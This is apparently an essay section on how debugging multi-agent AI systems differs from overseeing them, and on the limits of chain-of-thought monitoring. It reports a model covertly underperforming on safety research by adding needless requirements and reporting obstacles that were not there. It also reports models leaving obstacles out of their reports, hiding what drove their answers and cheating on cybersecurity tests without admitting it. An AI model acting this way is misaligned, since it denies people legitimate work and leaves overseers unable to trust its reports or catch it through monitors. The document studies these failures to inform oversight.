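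People also need to check what automated debuggers conclude. Even the best misidentify the step that caused the failure in many runs, and they may not report when the evidence is ambiguous. If a debugger attributes a failure to the lead agent's instruction, a developer who can read that instruction can check the claim in seconds.

A developer could instead apply the suggested repair and see whether the product improves. This may be enough for small faults with good tests. The Chicago example shows why it doesn't always work, and testing a change properly can take many runs. When a mistake is serious, or they have to explain it to a customer, people also need a reason they can check. Much of the need for readable messages could therefore remain after debugging is automated, but people would read fewer of them.

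### Readable text can leave out what drove a model

Messages and written reasoning are different kinds of evidence. When subagent A receives "Research the semiconductor shortage", those words are its instruction, whatever the lead agent intended. The lead agent's written reasoning might explain why it chose those words, but can leave out factors that influenced the choice.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between legibility, coverage and faithfulness in a model's reasoning. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the steps the model needed for its answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer, and reasoning that is clear and looks complete can still be unfaithful.

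Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports tests in which models did not mention hints that had changed their answers. It also reports a test in which a model overlooked more violations after reading another model's reasoning. Training can make the problem worse. Rewarding a model for answers that look good may also change its reasoning, because it produces both with some of the same weights (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

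Models are also getting better at working without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when the base model gets better at predicting text and when its architecture changes in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

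Written reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* requires only that a monitor can see what the model used the text to think about. If a harmful task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the plan has to appear in its written reasoning. As models manage harder tasks without writing, this protection covers fewer harmful tasks.

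Agents still need to send each other messages despite this trend, because subagent A has to receive its task however well the lead agent reasons without writing. But those messages can be incomplete. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

Suppose subagent A can't open the best source on the 2021 shortage and doesn't mention this in its findings. The developer can see exactly what the lead agent received, but has to check the tool records to find out what was missing.

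### Debugging and oversight need different evidence

Debugging usually starts with a bad result and ends when the product works, but oversight covers more than mistakes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should also detect unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

A case from OpenAI illustrates the difference. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary requirements to safety research, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a coding test, the model met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers noticed the problem, the model's reasoning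 contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it.

There is no evidence that the model did this strategically. A developer who only wants the work done may not need to know why it happened. The tool records can show that an obstacle doesn't exist, and the developer can change the prompt and try again. If the work improves, that is enough for the developer, whether the model was confused, reluctant or hiding something. People responsible for oversight need to know which it was, because a model that conceals its reluctance may do the same on a task where nobody notices.

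Some misconduct also produces good results. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when asked, the models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. They often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a model that was would have good reason to make its results look right.

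A developer who investigates only failed runs would never open the log of a run in which an agent cheated and appeared to succeed. A vendor could therefore meet most debugging needs by providing readable copies of messages from failed runs. Overseers would also need the messages from runs that seemed to go well.
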